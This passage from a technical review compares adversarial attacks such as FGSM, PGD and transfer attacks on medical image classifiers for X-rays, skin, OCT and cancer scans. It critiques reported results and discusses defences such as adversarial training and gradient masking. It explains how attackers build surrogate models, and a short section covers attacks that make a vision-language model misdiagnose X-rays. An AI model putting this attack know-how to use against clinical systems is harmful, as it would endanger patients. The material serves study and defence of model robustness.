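| ResNet-8 | 24.6% | 15.1% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 63.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 49.4% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
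| ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 0.8% | 49.1% | 43.6% | 68.7% | 36.1% |

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that simpler networks are more robust, and advise medical users who lack the expertise to defend a model to choose the smallest one that performs adequately. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest. CBR-LargeT did far better than the rest, and ResNet-8 came second under PGD on every dataset, but the three larger ResNets show no consistent order. On skin images, the differences between these three are also smaller than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of about 15 points for ResNet-50 under PGD.

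CBR-LargeT differs from the ResNets in more than size. It has no skip connections (links that let a signal bypass layers), and its filters cover larger areas of the image at each step. It isn't obviously small, since the description of its layers implies about 8.5 million weights in its convolutions alone. It is shallow, so the result may reflect depth or design more than the number of parameters. Rodriguez and colleagues also didn't run a black-box attack, which could have shown whether gradient masking explained part of CBR-LargeT's advantage.

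The table uses the budgets at which the networks differed most, so the gaps between networks would be smaller at other values. For skin, this budget was a tenth of a grey level, which a 256-level file can't store. The clean results also seem to contain an error, because all four ResNets have the same accuracy on skin as on OCT, to two decimal places. This does not affect the results under attack.

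A second set of results covers adversarially trained ResNets, but it includes only PGD attacks, so it can't show how FGSM compares on defended models. Of these networks, the small ResNet-8 was the most robust on chest and skin images, and ResNet-50 on OCT. But *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* tested defences on skin images and found two small networks designed for mobile devices, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2, exceptionally difficult to defend.

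### One step against many

PGD did at least as much damage as FGSM in every test that included both, but its advantage varied with the images and the budget. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, PGD lowered accuracy on two-class chest X-rays by 15.7 percentage points more than FGSM at ε = 0.3/255. At 1/255, the gap was only 1.9 points on those X-rays and 1.2 points on retinal photographs, because FGSM alone left very little accuracy to remove. On skin images, the gap at 1/255 was 29.6 points.

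In the undefended ResNet-50 models of Rodriguez and colleagues, the accuracy gap between FGSM and PGD was 8.5 points on chest X-rays at ε = 1, 5.5 points on skin images at ε = 0.1 and 32.5 points on OCT at ε = 2. There is no single budget at which FGSM becomes as effective as PGD. A small gap can also mean that neither attack has lowered accuracy much. For CBR-LargeT on chest X-rays, the gap was only 0.5 points, but both attacks left accuracy above 88%.

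Testing OCT classifiers with only FGSM could lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. Under FGSM, the larger network, ResNet-50, kept 68.7% accuracy and ResNet-8 kept 63.9%, a difference within the variation between training runs. Under PGD, ResNet-50 fell to 36.1% while ResNet-8 kept 55.9%.

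## Chest X-rays attacked without access to the model

An attacker who can't compute the gradients of a hospital's X-ray model can still try a transfer attack, using adversarial images made with a surrogate model. Transfer attacks usually do less damage than white-box attacks, and PGD can lose its advantage over FGSM.

### How a transfer attack works

The attacker first needs a surrogate model that does the same job as the target. For chest X-rays, the attacker could download a public set of labelled images and train a standard network on them. An attacker who can query the target doesn't need labelled data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how an attacker can submit synthetic inputs to the target and use its outputs as training labels. With only 800 queries, attacks on commercial classification systems reached misclassification rates of 96.19% for Amazon's and 88.94%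 for Google's.

The attacker then runs FGSM, PGD or JSMA on the surrogate and submits the altered images to the target. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that whether these images fool the target depends partly on luck if the attacker trained the surrogate independently, but an attacker who trains it to imitate the target can improve the odds with more effort.

### Why the examples carry over

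A surrogate can be quite a poor copy and still work. The toy clinical model has the weights (4, −2, 1, 0.5) and gives its patient a score of 0.5. Suppose that the attacker's surrogate has the weights (3, −1, 2, −0.5), so the first three weights have the wrong size and the fourth has the wrong sign. FGSM uses only the signs. With ε = 0.1, it lowers the first and third lab values and raises the second and fourth, which changes the target's score by

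0.1 × (−4 − 2 − 1 + 0.5) = −0.65

The target's score falls to −0.15 and the diagnosis changes. White-box FGSM lowered it only slightly further, to −0.25. But if the surrogate's only wrong sign had been on the first weight, the target's score would have risen to 0.55 and the attack would have failed.

Researchers compare deep networks by their decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted class changes, because these networks have no single list of weights to compare. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found that adversarial changes span a space of about 25 dimensions and that two models share a significant part of it. They also found that the boundaries of different models lie close together in every kind of direction, including harmless ones. If two boundaries are closer to each other than to the patient's image, a change that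 moves the image across one will probably move it across the other.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) discusses the objection to this account that similarity is symmetrical but transfer often isn't. Examples made on model A may fool model B more often than examples made on B fool A. This may be because transfer also depends on how smooth the loss is, which *RobustBlack* lists as a factor alongside gradient similarity. Each model's loss has its own smoothness, so one model could be a better surrogate than the other. Examples made on simpler or shallower models do tend to transfer better to complex ones.

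*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) attributes the similarity between separately trained models to their data, which contain features that predict the label well but that a small change can destroy. In an X-ray, such a feature might be a faint texture that tends to accompany a disease. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn the same fragile features, and an attack on those features will then work on all of them.

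### Why more steps can transfer worse

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones on ImageNet, and concluded that single-step attacks were the best choice for a black-box attacker. The usual explanation is overfitting. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Better Transferability via Masking Unimportant Parameters* (2023) cites an analogy that compares the surrogate to training data and the target to test data. Each PGD step strengthens the attack on the surrogate, but some of the improvement may depend on quirks that the target doesn't share.

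The curved model used earlier to compare FGSM and PGD can serve as the surrogate here. Its score is 0.045 − 0.5a − 0.1b + max(0, b − 0.03), and the attack succeeds if the score falls below zero. Suppose the target's score is 0.055 − 0.5a − 0.1b, which has the same slopes but starts slightly higher and has no bend at b = 0.03.

| Attack on the surrogate | a | b | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
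|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.055 | −0.005 |
| PGD, best point | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.007 | 0.003 |

PGD fools the surrogate but not the target because it limits b to avoid a bend that only the surrogate has. FGSM does not adjust for the bend, so it fails on the surrogate but succeeds on the target.

Dong and colleagues argued that iterative attacks transfer poorly because they greedily follow each new gradient, which can lead them into poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss. They added momentum, which steadies the updates and lets the attacker take more steps with less loss of transfer.

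Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, dispute the overfitting explanation. Researchers often give iterative attacks just enough steps to reach ε, which can leave some pixels short of their limits, as with BIM. Apart from clipping, FGSM's change has the greatest L2 length the budget allows, so the iterative attack may transfer worse partly because its change is smaller.

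To test the overfitting explanation, Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at ε = 16/255 with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The transfer rate rose with more steps, overtook FGSM's and then levelled off, even though overfitting should get worse as steps are added. The L2 length of the change to the image rose along with the transfer rate. They note that length can't be the only factor, because then no iterative attack could beat FGSM.

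### A COVID-19 classifier and its surrogate

In *Defending against adversarial attacks on Covid-19 classifier*, Kansal, Krishna and colleagues (2022) tested both attacks on models that classify chest X-rays as COVID-19, other pneumonia or normal. The target was COVID-Net, a published network designed for this task. The surrogate was VGG-19, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet, which the researchers trained further on CovidX, the image collection also used to train COVID-Net.

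They drew ε at random between 0.8 and 8, probably in grey levels, and did not report the number of PGD steps. The white-box results in the table are for the surrogate, so the two columns describe different models.

| Images | VGG-19, attacked directly | COVID-Net, attacked by transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91% | 87% |
| FGSM | 8% | 64% |
| PGD | 8% | 67% |

The transferred FGSM images lowered COVID-Net's accuracy by 23 percentage points. If no errors turned into right answers, the model misclassified about 26% of the images it had first classified correctly. The share was 23% for PGD, and about 91% for each attack on VGG-19.

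Kansal and colleagues called FGSM's lead on COVID-Net unexpected, but it is only three percentage points, or about 47 images if they attacked all 1,579 in their test set. If the two accuracies are independent, the gap has a standard error of 1.7 points, and chance alone would produce one at least this large about 8% of the time. If both attacks altered the same images, an image-by-image comparison would be more sensitive, but it would need results that the paper doesn't include.

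The number of images attacked is also uncertain. With one of the defences described below, COVID-Net had an accuracy of 33% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.50 for normal images and zero for the other two classes. A model that classified every image as normal would get these figures on a set with equal numbers of each class. But normal images made up 56% of the 1,579, so the attacked images were probably a different set.

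A larger sample would not show which attack transfers better either, because the experiment used one surrogate and one target. Retraining either network could easily change the result by more than three points. The random budgets could also have skewed the comparison if the two attacks drew different values. The study shows that PGD's extra steps gave no visible advantage for this pair of networks, but not that FGSM transfers better in general.

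Kansal and colleagues defended against the attack with a denoiser, a second network that cleans each image before classification. They trained it to make VGG-19's logits for the cleaned image match those for the original. It raised VGG-19's accuracy under attack from 8% to 82%, but lowered COVID-Net's from 64% to 33%. Adding a penalty for differences between pixels gave 76% for VGG-19 and 38% for COVID-Net. The denoiser had learned corrections that suited VGG-19, the surrogate, and these lowered COVID-Net's accuracy more than the attack had.

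### What the surrogate and target have in common

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues studied transfer more systematically in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They used Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 networks with 88,702 retinal photographs to detect diabetic retinopathy, 112,120 chest X-rays to detect 14 findings, and 327,680 small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes to detect the spread of breast cancer. The attacker could not query the target network, and any wrong answer counted as a success.

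The table compares the two attacks at several perturbation budgets (ε), on networks trained from scratch on the same data. It gives the target's AUC, so lower values mean more damage. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.02 is about 2.5 grey levels. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01.

| Attack | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
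| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| PGD, ε = 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.36 |

FGSM did more damage than PGD at small perturbation budgets, most clearly on retinal photographs. On chest X-rays, the two attacks tied at ε = 0.03 (an AUC of 0.52), and PGD did more damage from 0.04 upwards. Any claim that one attack transfers better than the other should therefore specify the budget.

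Bortsova and colleagues also checked whether noise without the adversarial pattern could have caused the damage. They shuffled each change at random across the pixels, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern. At ε = 0.02, the shuffled noise lowered the AUC by no more than 0.01, so FGSM's lead on retinal photographs came from the pattern. At 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise lowered the AUC for retinal photographs from 0.86 to 0.73, while shuffled PGD noise lowered it only to 0.84, so part of FGSM's effect at large ε was ordinary image corruption.

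Zhang and colleagues' explanation only partly fits these results. At ε = 0.02, PGD's steps totalled ten times the budget, more than enough to change pixels by the full amount allowed. Yet its changes were still less visible than FGSM's by a standard measure of image similarity, which suggests that many pixels changed by less than that amount. PGD might also have done better with smaller steps, since each step at ε = 0.01 was as large as the whole budget.

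For the remaining experiments, the researchers chose ε = 0.02, the largest budget at which the changes looked subtle to them in all three kinds of image. The changes were most noticeable on X-rays. The next table shows the effect of giving the attacker different training data or a different network design. Each figure is an average of the FGSM and PGD results, again for networks trained from scratch.

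| Surrogate | Eye | Chest | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Other design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other design, other data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The "other data" came from different patients in the same collection and was similar in size, but using it still weakened both attacks when the surrogate and target models had the same design. A real attacker might face a larger difference, because a hospital's private images could come from different scanners and kinds of patients. Using half as much surrogate data also weakened the attack on retinal photographs, raising the AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75 when the designs matched.

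Pretraining had the largest effect. When both networks had the same design and started from ImageNet weights, the attacks lowered the AUC for retinal photographs from 0.94 to 0.00. When the networks were trained from scratch, the AUC fell to 0.44. On chest X-rays, the AUC under attack was 0.31 with pretraining and 0.48 without it. The effect was smaller but still present when the two networks had different designs, and it occurred with both FGSM and PGD. Finlayson and colleagues had used pretrained networks of one design on the same data, which may be why their transferred attack on retinal photographs was almost as damaging as their white-box attack.

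Lymph node images showed the opposite, with an AUC of 0.61 for pretrained pairs and 0.41 for pairs trained from scratch. Pretraining had not improved diagnosis on these images either. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that a network keeps more of what it learned from ImageNet when that knowledge is useful, and that what both networks keep brings their decision boundaries closer together.

The researchers recommend that developers of clinical systems consider avoiding popular designs, ImageNet pretraining and public training data, and that they keep design details private. Avoiding pretraining can reduce performance, though. Among networks trained on about 3,900 retinal photographs, the attacks barely affected those trained from scratch, but their AUC was only 0.61 to begin with. Pretrained networks reached an AUC of 0.88, which fell to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same design. The researchers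 suggest using these measures in addition to explicit defences, and only where they don't seriously reduce performance.

### Two later X-ray studies

*Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models* (Akhtom, Singh and Chew, 2024) appears at first to show a much larger lead for FGSM. The study used a ResNet-50 to make adversarial X-rays and tested them on EfficientNet-B0, with both networks trained to separate COVID-19 from normal images. At ε = 0.01, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy was 79% under FGSM and 95% under PGD.

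PGD was also weaker than FGSM on the ResNet-50 itself, which kept 96% accuracy under PGD and 92% under FGSM. A well-configured PGD should do at least as well as FGSM on an undefended network, so PGD may have been poorly configured here. The attacks also used different numbers of images, 5,259 for FGSM and 3,315 for PGD.

The direction of the errors is odd too. An untargeted attack should push COVID-19 images towards "normal", but EfficientNet-B0 still classified every one of them correctly. All its errors were normal images labelled as COVID-19, and at ε = 0.05 it labelled every image that way. The network may have responded to any kind of noise by predicting COVID-19. A test with shuffled noise, like that of Bortsova and colleagues, could have checked this.

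In *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024) report the opposite order, with PGD doing more damage than FGSM on X-rays of children with pneumonia. They place their work among black-box studies but don't identify the model that supplied the gradients. Their headline figure, a 67% drop in accuracy under PGD, is an error, because VGG-16's accuracy fell from 86% to 33%, a drop of 53 points.

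The other results are also hard to trust. Accuracy was between 28% and 38% at every budget from 0.001 to 0.4, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three classes. Average recall on unaltered images was only 0.33 to 0.38, but the paper reports 83–86% accuracy on those images, and recall weighted by class size must equal accuracy. Labels matched to the wrong images could produce this pattern. The paper's table of earlier studies is also a poor basis for ranking the attacks. Its accuracy drops for Kansal and colleagues match the original study, but it lists 7.41% as another study's drop in accuracy, while an earlier table in the paper lists 7.41% as the accuracy that remained.

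### Transferring JSMA examples

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, one of the first practical transfer attacks with a surrogate model used both FGSM and JSMA. In principle, JSMA depends more than FGSM does on the surrogate being right about individual features. If a surrogate of the toy model gave most weight to the fourth lab value, JSMA might lower only that value to zero. The target's score would then fall from 0.5 to 0.3, too little to change the diagnosis.

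*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) measured how often such examples transfer when the attack has no target class and a distortion limit of 1%. The logit version succeeded on 65.9% of inputs on the substitute and had a transfer rate of 43%, compared with 75.3% and 48.1% for the probability version. A weighted variant of the probability version did better on the substitute (77.1%) but transferred less well (44.8%), as PGD sometimes does compared with FGSM. Another variant had the highest rates on both measures (80.1% and 50.3%), so greater success on the substitute doesn't always reduce transfer. These figures only compare versions of JSMA, so they can't be used to rank it against FGSM or PGD, especially on X-rays.

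### Vision-language models

Newer medical systems include vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Recent transfer attacks on these models use purpose-built methods. *When Background Matters* (2026) presents one for medical models, called MedFocusLeak. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tested another on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model, using 25 chest X-rays from each of four classes: normal, COVID-19, viral pneumonia and lung opacity. The researchers prompted the model to act as a radiologist and give a diagnosis. The paper reports that imperceptible changes caused systematic and confident misdiagnoses, though the test was small.

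The success of specialised attacks doesn't show how plain FGSM and PGD would rank. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested both on CLIPSeg, a model that outlines the part of an image described in a text prompt. The attacks only marginally reduced the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines. But they were white-box attacks, so it remains unclear whether FGSM can match or beat PGD against a vision-language model when the attacker has only a surrogate.

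*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) argues that robustness tests should go beyond FGSM and PGD as X-ray systems move towards foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The results on pretraining suggest a risk when several products start from the same public foundation model, because an attacker can build a surrogate from the same weights.

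## Cancer scans, and models trained to resist attack

Joel, Umrao and colleagues attacked three cancer classifiers at several perturbation budgets, then retrained the models on attacked images to make them more resistant. The work appeared in 2021 as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models* and in a cancer informatics journal in 2022 as *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*.

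The three classifiers decided whether a lesion was cancerous. The first used 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, the second 1,696 breast lesions from mammograms, and the third 4,000 brain lesions from MRI scans. Each was a pretrained VGG-16 network that the researchers trained further on two thirds of its images and tested on the rest. They also trained the same kind of network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for comparison.

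The attacks were white-box FGSM, BIM and PGD. BIM took 10 steps of ε/10 and PGD took 10 of ε/4. According to the paper's equations, both started from the unaltered image, so they differed only in step size. The table gives accuracy under each attack.

| Attack | ε | CT | Mammogram | MRI | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 86.1% |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 52.0% | 47.0% | 77.3% | 99.1% | 85.3% |
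| FGSM | 0.002 | 34.6% | 30.0% | 56.4% | 99.1% | 82.4% |
| FGSM | 0.004 | 31.1% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 99.0% | 74.3% |
| FGSM | 0.006 | 31.6% | 23.9% | 40.4% | 99.0% | 65.3% |
| BIM | 0.001 | 45.0% | 46.1% | 64.2% | 99.1% | 85.3% |
| BIM | 0.002 | 27.7% | 28.6% | 29.0% | 99.1% | 82.1% |
| BIM | 0.004 | 25.9% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| BIM | 0.006 | 25.8% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 98.9% | 62.3% |
| PGD | 0.001 | 41.8% | 45.4% | 61.4% | 99.1% | 85.3% |
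| PGD | 0.002 | 26.9% | 27.7% | 24.3% | 99.1% | 81.9% |
| PGD | 0.004 | 25.6% | 23.9% | 6.4% | 99.0% | 71.9% |
| PGD | 0.006 | 25.6% | 23.6% | 6.4% | 98.9% | 60.0% |

PGD did more damage than FGSM on all three kinds of scan. The gap reached almost 37 percentage points on MRI but never exceeded 2.3 on mammograms. BIM came between the two or tied with PGD. Its steps added up to exactly ε, as in the experiments of Ma and colleagues.

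The paper gives the pixel range as 0 to 1 but also mentions rescaling the pixels to unit variance. If ε refers to the 0-to-1 scale, rounding would erase the changes made under the smallest budget when the image is saved to an ordinary file.

### When an attack reverses every answer

At ε = 0.006, PGD cut accuracy to 23.57% on mammograms and 6.36% on MRI, exactly 100% minus the respective clean accuracies of 76.43% and 93.64%. The CT result fits the same pattern to within about a point. PGD probably reversed every answer, including the wrong ones. An attack that raised the loss for the true label would have left the original errors in place and pushed accuracy towards zero, so these attacks probably moved each image away from the model's own prediction.

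A follow-up on the same scans, *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023), supports this reading. It tested the classifiers on equal numbers of clean and BIM-attacked images. Accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.6% on all three datasets, as it would be if the attack made right answers wrong and wrong answers right.

If PGD did reverse every answer, it succeeded on every image the model had first classified correctly, so the remaining 23.57% accuracy on mammograms is not a sign of resistance. The number of points lost is also misleading. When every answer flips, a model with clean accuracy c loses 2c − 100 points, which is 52.9 for mammograms and 87.3 for MRI. The MRI model lost more only because it was more accurate to begin with. A later review, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, cites the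 accuracies at ε = 0.004 as evidence of fragility. They are good evidence that all three models are fragile, but not that one kind of scan is more fragile than another.

### Are the scans more fragile, or just larger?

Joel and colleagues concluded that medical images are more vulnerable than non-medical ones. PGD and BIM needed a perturbation budget of less than 0.004 to make the medical models misclassify most images, compared with more than 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and more than 0.07 on MNIST.

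However, the images also differed in size. The CT and MRI inputs were 224 × 224 pixels and the mammograms 116 × 116, while the images in both non-medical sets were 32 × 32. A CT image had 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, and at a fixed ε the combined effect of small changes grows with the number of pixels.

Measuring the changes by L2 length removes much of the difference. Moving every pixel of a 32 × 32 image by 0.01 gives the same L2 length as moving every pixel of a 224 × 224 image by 0.0014. PGD brought MRI accuracy below 50% somewhere between 0.001 and 0.002, so by this measure the MRI model was about as fragile as the CIFAR-10 one. The CT and mammogram models fell below 50% before 0.001, but they started at about 75%, so a smaller drop was enough. The MNIST model still looks much more robust. A comparison with photographs of the same size would have better tested whether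 medical content matters.

The researchers also used PGD to find images that the models were more likely to misclassify. They removed the 20% of test images whose predicted class PGD could change with the smallest perturbations. Accuracy on the remaining clean images rose to 81.3% for CT, 80.1% for mammograms and 98.8% for MRI, gains of 4 to 6 points. They suggest having a radiologist read the removed images. PGD can easily change the prediction for images near the decision boundary, and the model is more likely to misclassify those images even without an attack, so simply removing the images on which the model is least confident might work as well.

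### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training instead looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered every input as harmfully as possible. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

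where S is the set of permitted changes, such as all those with an L∞ size of at most ε. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the two alternate:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on them against the model's current weights.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and return to step 1.

The attack has to start over on each batch because the weights have changed. With seven PGD steps, training on an attacked image takes about eight times as much computation as training on a clean one.

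If the highest loss within the budget is low enough for a given image, no permitted change can fool the model on it. But PGD finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so a low training loss under PGD does not prove that the model is robust.

Suppose that in the toy clinical model, the fourth lab value averages 0.55 in patients with the disease and 0.45 in those without it. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift the values enough to swap the two averages. A positive weight on this value improves predictions for clean data but worsens them for attacked data, and a negative weight does the reverse. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero. The model loses a weak but real predictor of the disease, which is one reason robust models are often less accurate on clean data.

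### How much the cancer models gained

For adversarial training, Joel and colleagues filled half of each batch with PGD images, generated in seven steps from a random start. They set ε to 0.003 for CT, 0.002 for mammograms and 0.004 for MRI. The next table shows accuracy under attack at ε = 0.002, before and after this training.

| Attack | CT, before | CT, after | Mammogram, before | Mammogram, after | MRI, before | MRI, after |
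|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.6% | 70.8% | 30.0% | 64.3% | 56.4% | 88.6% |
| BIM | 27.7% | 68.9% | 28.6% | 63.6% | 29.0% | 87.4% |
| PGD | 26.9% | 67.7% | 27.7% | 63.4% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

Accuracy under PGD rose by 40.8 points on CT, 35.7 on mammograms and 62.9 on MRI. The paper's text gives gains of 42.9 points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but these do not match the accuracies printed beside them and may be the largest gains at any budget. The difference in accuracy between FGSM and PGD also shrank, from 32 points to 1.4 on MRI.

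These tests kept attacks within the budgets used in training, and the benefit fell when attacks exceeded them. Training with a very small budget limited the gain, while too large a budget stopped the model from learning, so it did poorly on both clean and attacked images.

The loss of clean accuracy may partly depend on how the training handles batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using their average and spread across a batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so one set of statistics may suit neither. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* reports that chest X-ray models with separate statistics for the two kinds of image had no significant loss of AUC. The paper also describes the large size of the training set as important.

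In their 2023 follow-up, Joel and colleagues compared adversarial training with a detector that screens out attacked images. On the mixture of clean and BIM-attacked images, detection gave accuracies of 75.6% for CT, 76.4% for mammograms and 74.1% for MRI, while adversarial training gave 75.8%, 66.6% and 87.9%. The comparison favours detection because its accuracy leaves out images correctly flagged as attacked, whereas an adversarially trained model has to classify every image. Patients whose images the detector rejects still need a diagnosis. The detector's 76.4% for mammograms is the original model's accuracy on clean images.

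The detection results also differ from those of Ma and colleagues, who found FGSM the hardest attack to detect. At ε = 0.004, BIM was the hardest in 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and dataset, even though the detectors had trained on BIM images. BIM may have been harder to detect because it made smaller changes overall.

### Why L∞ training may not stop JSMA

The min–max formula offers protection only against changes in S, and JSMA's full-range changes usually fall outside a small L∞ budget.

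In the toy model, an L∞ change of 0.1 can lower the score by at most 0.75, so FGSM and PGD cannot reverse the diagnosis of a patient with a score of 1 at that budget. But if the patient's first lab value is 0.5, JSMA can reverse the diagnosis by lowering that value to zero, which reduces the score by 2.

L∞ training could even make a linear model easier for JSMA to attack, because it pushes weak weights towards zero. The model then depends on fewer features, so the attacker needs to change fewer of them.

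Resistance to small changes across the whole image can also protect a model against sparse attacks, if the pixels influence the score equally. Suppose a linear model gives equally large weights to all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. Moving every pixel by one grey level then has the same effect on the score as moving 197 pixels from black to white. A model that withstood the first change would also withstand a sparse attack on fewer than 197 pixels. The amount of protection depends on the model, so measuring it requires a sparse attack.

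### How FGSM training goes wrong

Adversarial training takes less computation with FGSM than with PGD, but FGSM treats the loss in the inner problem as linear, and training with it can fail badly. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM, higher than on clean images, but 0% under PGD.

Kurakin and colleagues had already noticed such suspiciously high scores on ImageNet and named the cause "label leaking". FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of each change, and the pattern of changes can be so regular that a model learns to predict the label from it.

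Suppose a laboratory reports the toy model's four values to one decimal place, and an attacker uses FGSM with ε = 0.03. The attack changes the values of a patient with the disease from (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4) to (0.47, 0.43, 0.57, 0.37). For a healthy patient, every change has the opposite sign, so the first value ends in 3 instead of 7. A flexible model could learn to diagnose attacked patients from the second decimal place, without learning anything about the disease.

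Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the model correctly classifies an example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. They re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, an effect small enough for the original researchers to miss. Kurakin and colleagues advise against using FGSM with the true label to evaluate robustness, and suggest using the model's most likely prediction instead.

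Removing the true label stops the leak, but one-step training is still not enough. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step examples that target the least likely class instead of using the true label. The table gives the network's ImageNet accuracy, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale. Both attacks target the least likely class.

| Training | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
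|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step examples | One step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary | Repeated steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One-step examples | Repeated steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy by 44 points under the one-step attack but by less than one point under a multi-step attack. Under untargeted BIM at the same budget, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% versus 25.9%).

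The other problem is that a model can bend its loss so that a single step misses. The curved model used earlier to compare FGSM and PGD had the score

s = 0.045 − 0.5a − 0.1b + max(0, b − 0.03)

FGSM at ε = 0.1 would lower the score to −0.015 and change the diagnosis if the last term were absent, but with the term it ends at 0.055 and leaves the diagnosis unchanged. The term has no effect on the clean patient's score, because a and b are zero there, so training on FGSM examples would favor adding it. PGD can still lower the score to −0.007, because some changes within the budget still alter the diagnosis.

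### Gradient masking

Such a bend is a mild form of gradient masking, in which the attacker can no longer use a model's gradients to find errors that still exist. In a more extreme form, the gradient is zero. Suppose software rounds each lab value to the nearest 0.1 before the toy model uses it. A very small change to the patient's record now has no effect, so all four slopes are zero. FGSM and BIM then leave the record unchanged, which would make the model appear perfectly resistant to an evaluator.

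An attacker could compute the model's gradient without the rounding. FGSM at ε = 0.1 would then give (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3), which the rounding does not change, so the score would fall to −0.25 as before.

A transfer attack that does more damage than a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Another sign is an FGSM attack that beats PGD at the same budget. A third is accuracy under attack that exceeds clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained networks did not show the first sign. They kept more than 95% accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10 under transfer attacks, compared with about 89% and 46% under the strongest white-box attacks.

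### AutoAttack and a comparison of five networks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with their rescaled loss. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square areas of the image at random and checks the model's outputs. Because it needs no gradients, it can find errors that gradient masking hides from the others.

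The combination also removes many of the choices that can make PGD look weak, such as the step size. It is now the usual benchmark for image classifiers and is often reported alongside PGD, but not all clinical studies in 2025 and 2026 have used it in full.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, from December 2025, trained five network designs to separate benign from malignant skin lesions, using 2,637 images for training and 660 for testing. It trained each design once in the ordinary way and once on PGD examples with ε = 2/255, then attacked both versions at 4/255. It calls its test AutoAttack but ran only two of the four parts, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack. Of the two parts it left out, Auto-PGD with the rescaled loss does not work on two-class tasks like this one, but FAB does.

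| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Two-part suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 88.9% | 65.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
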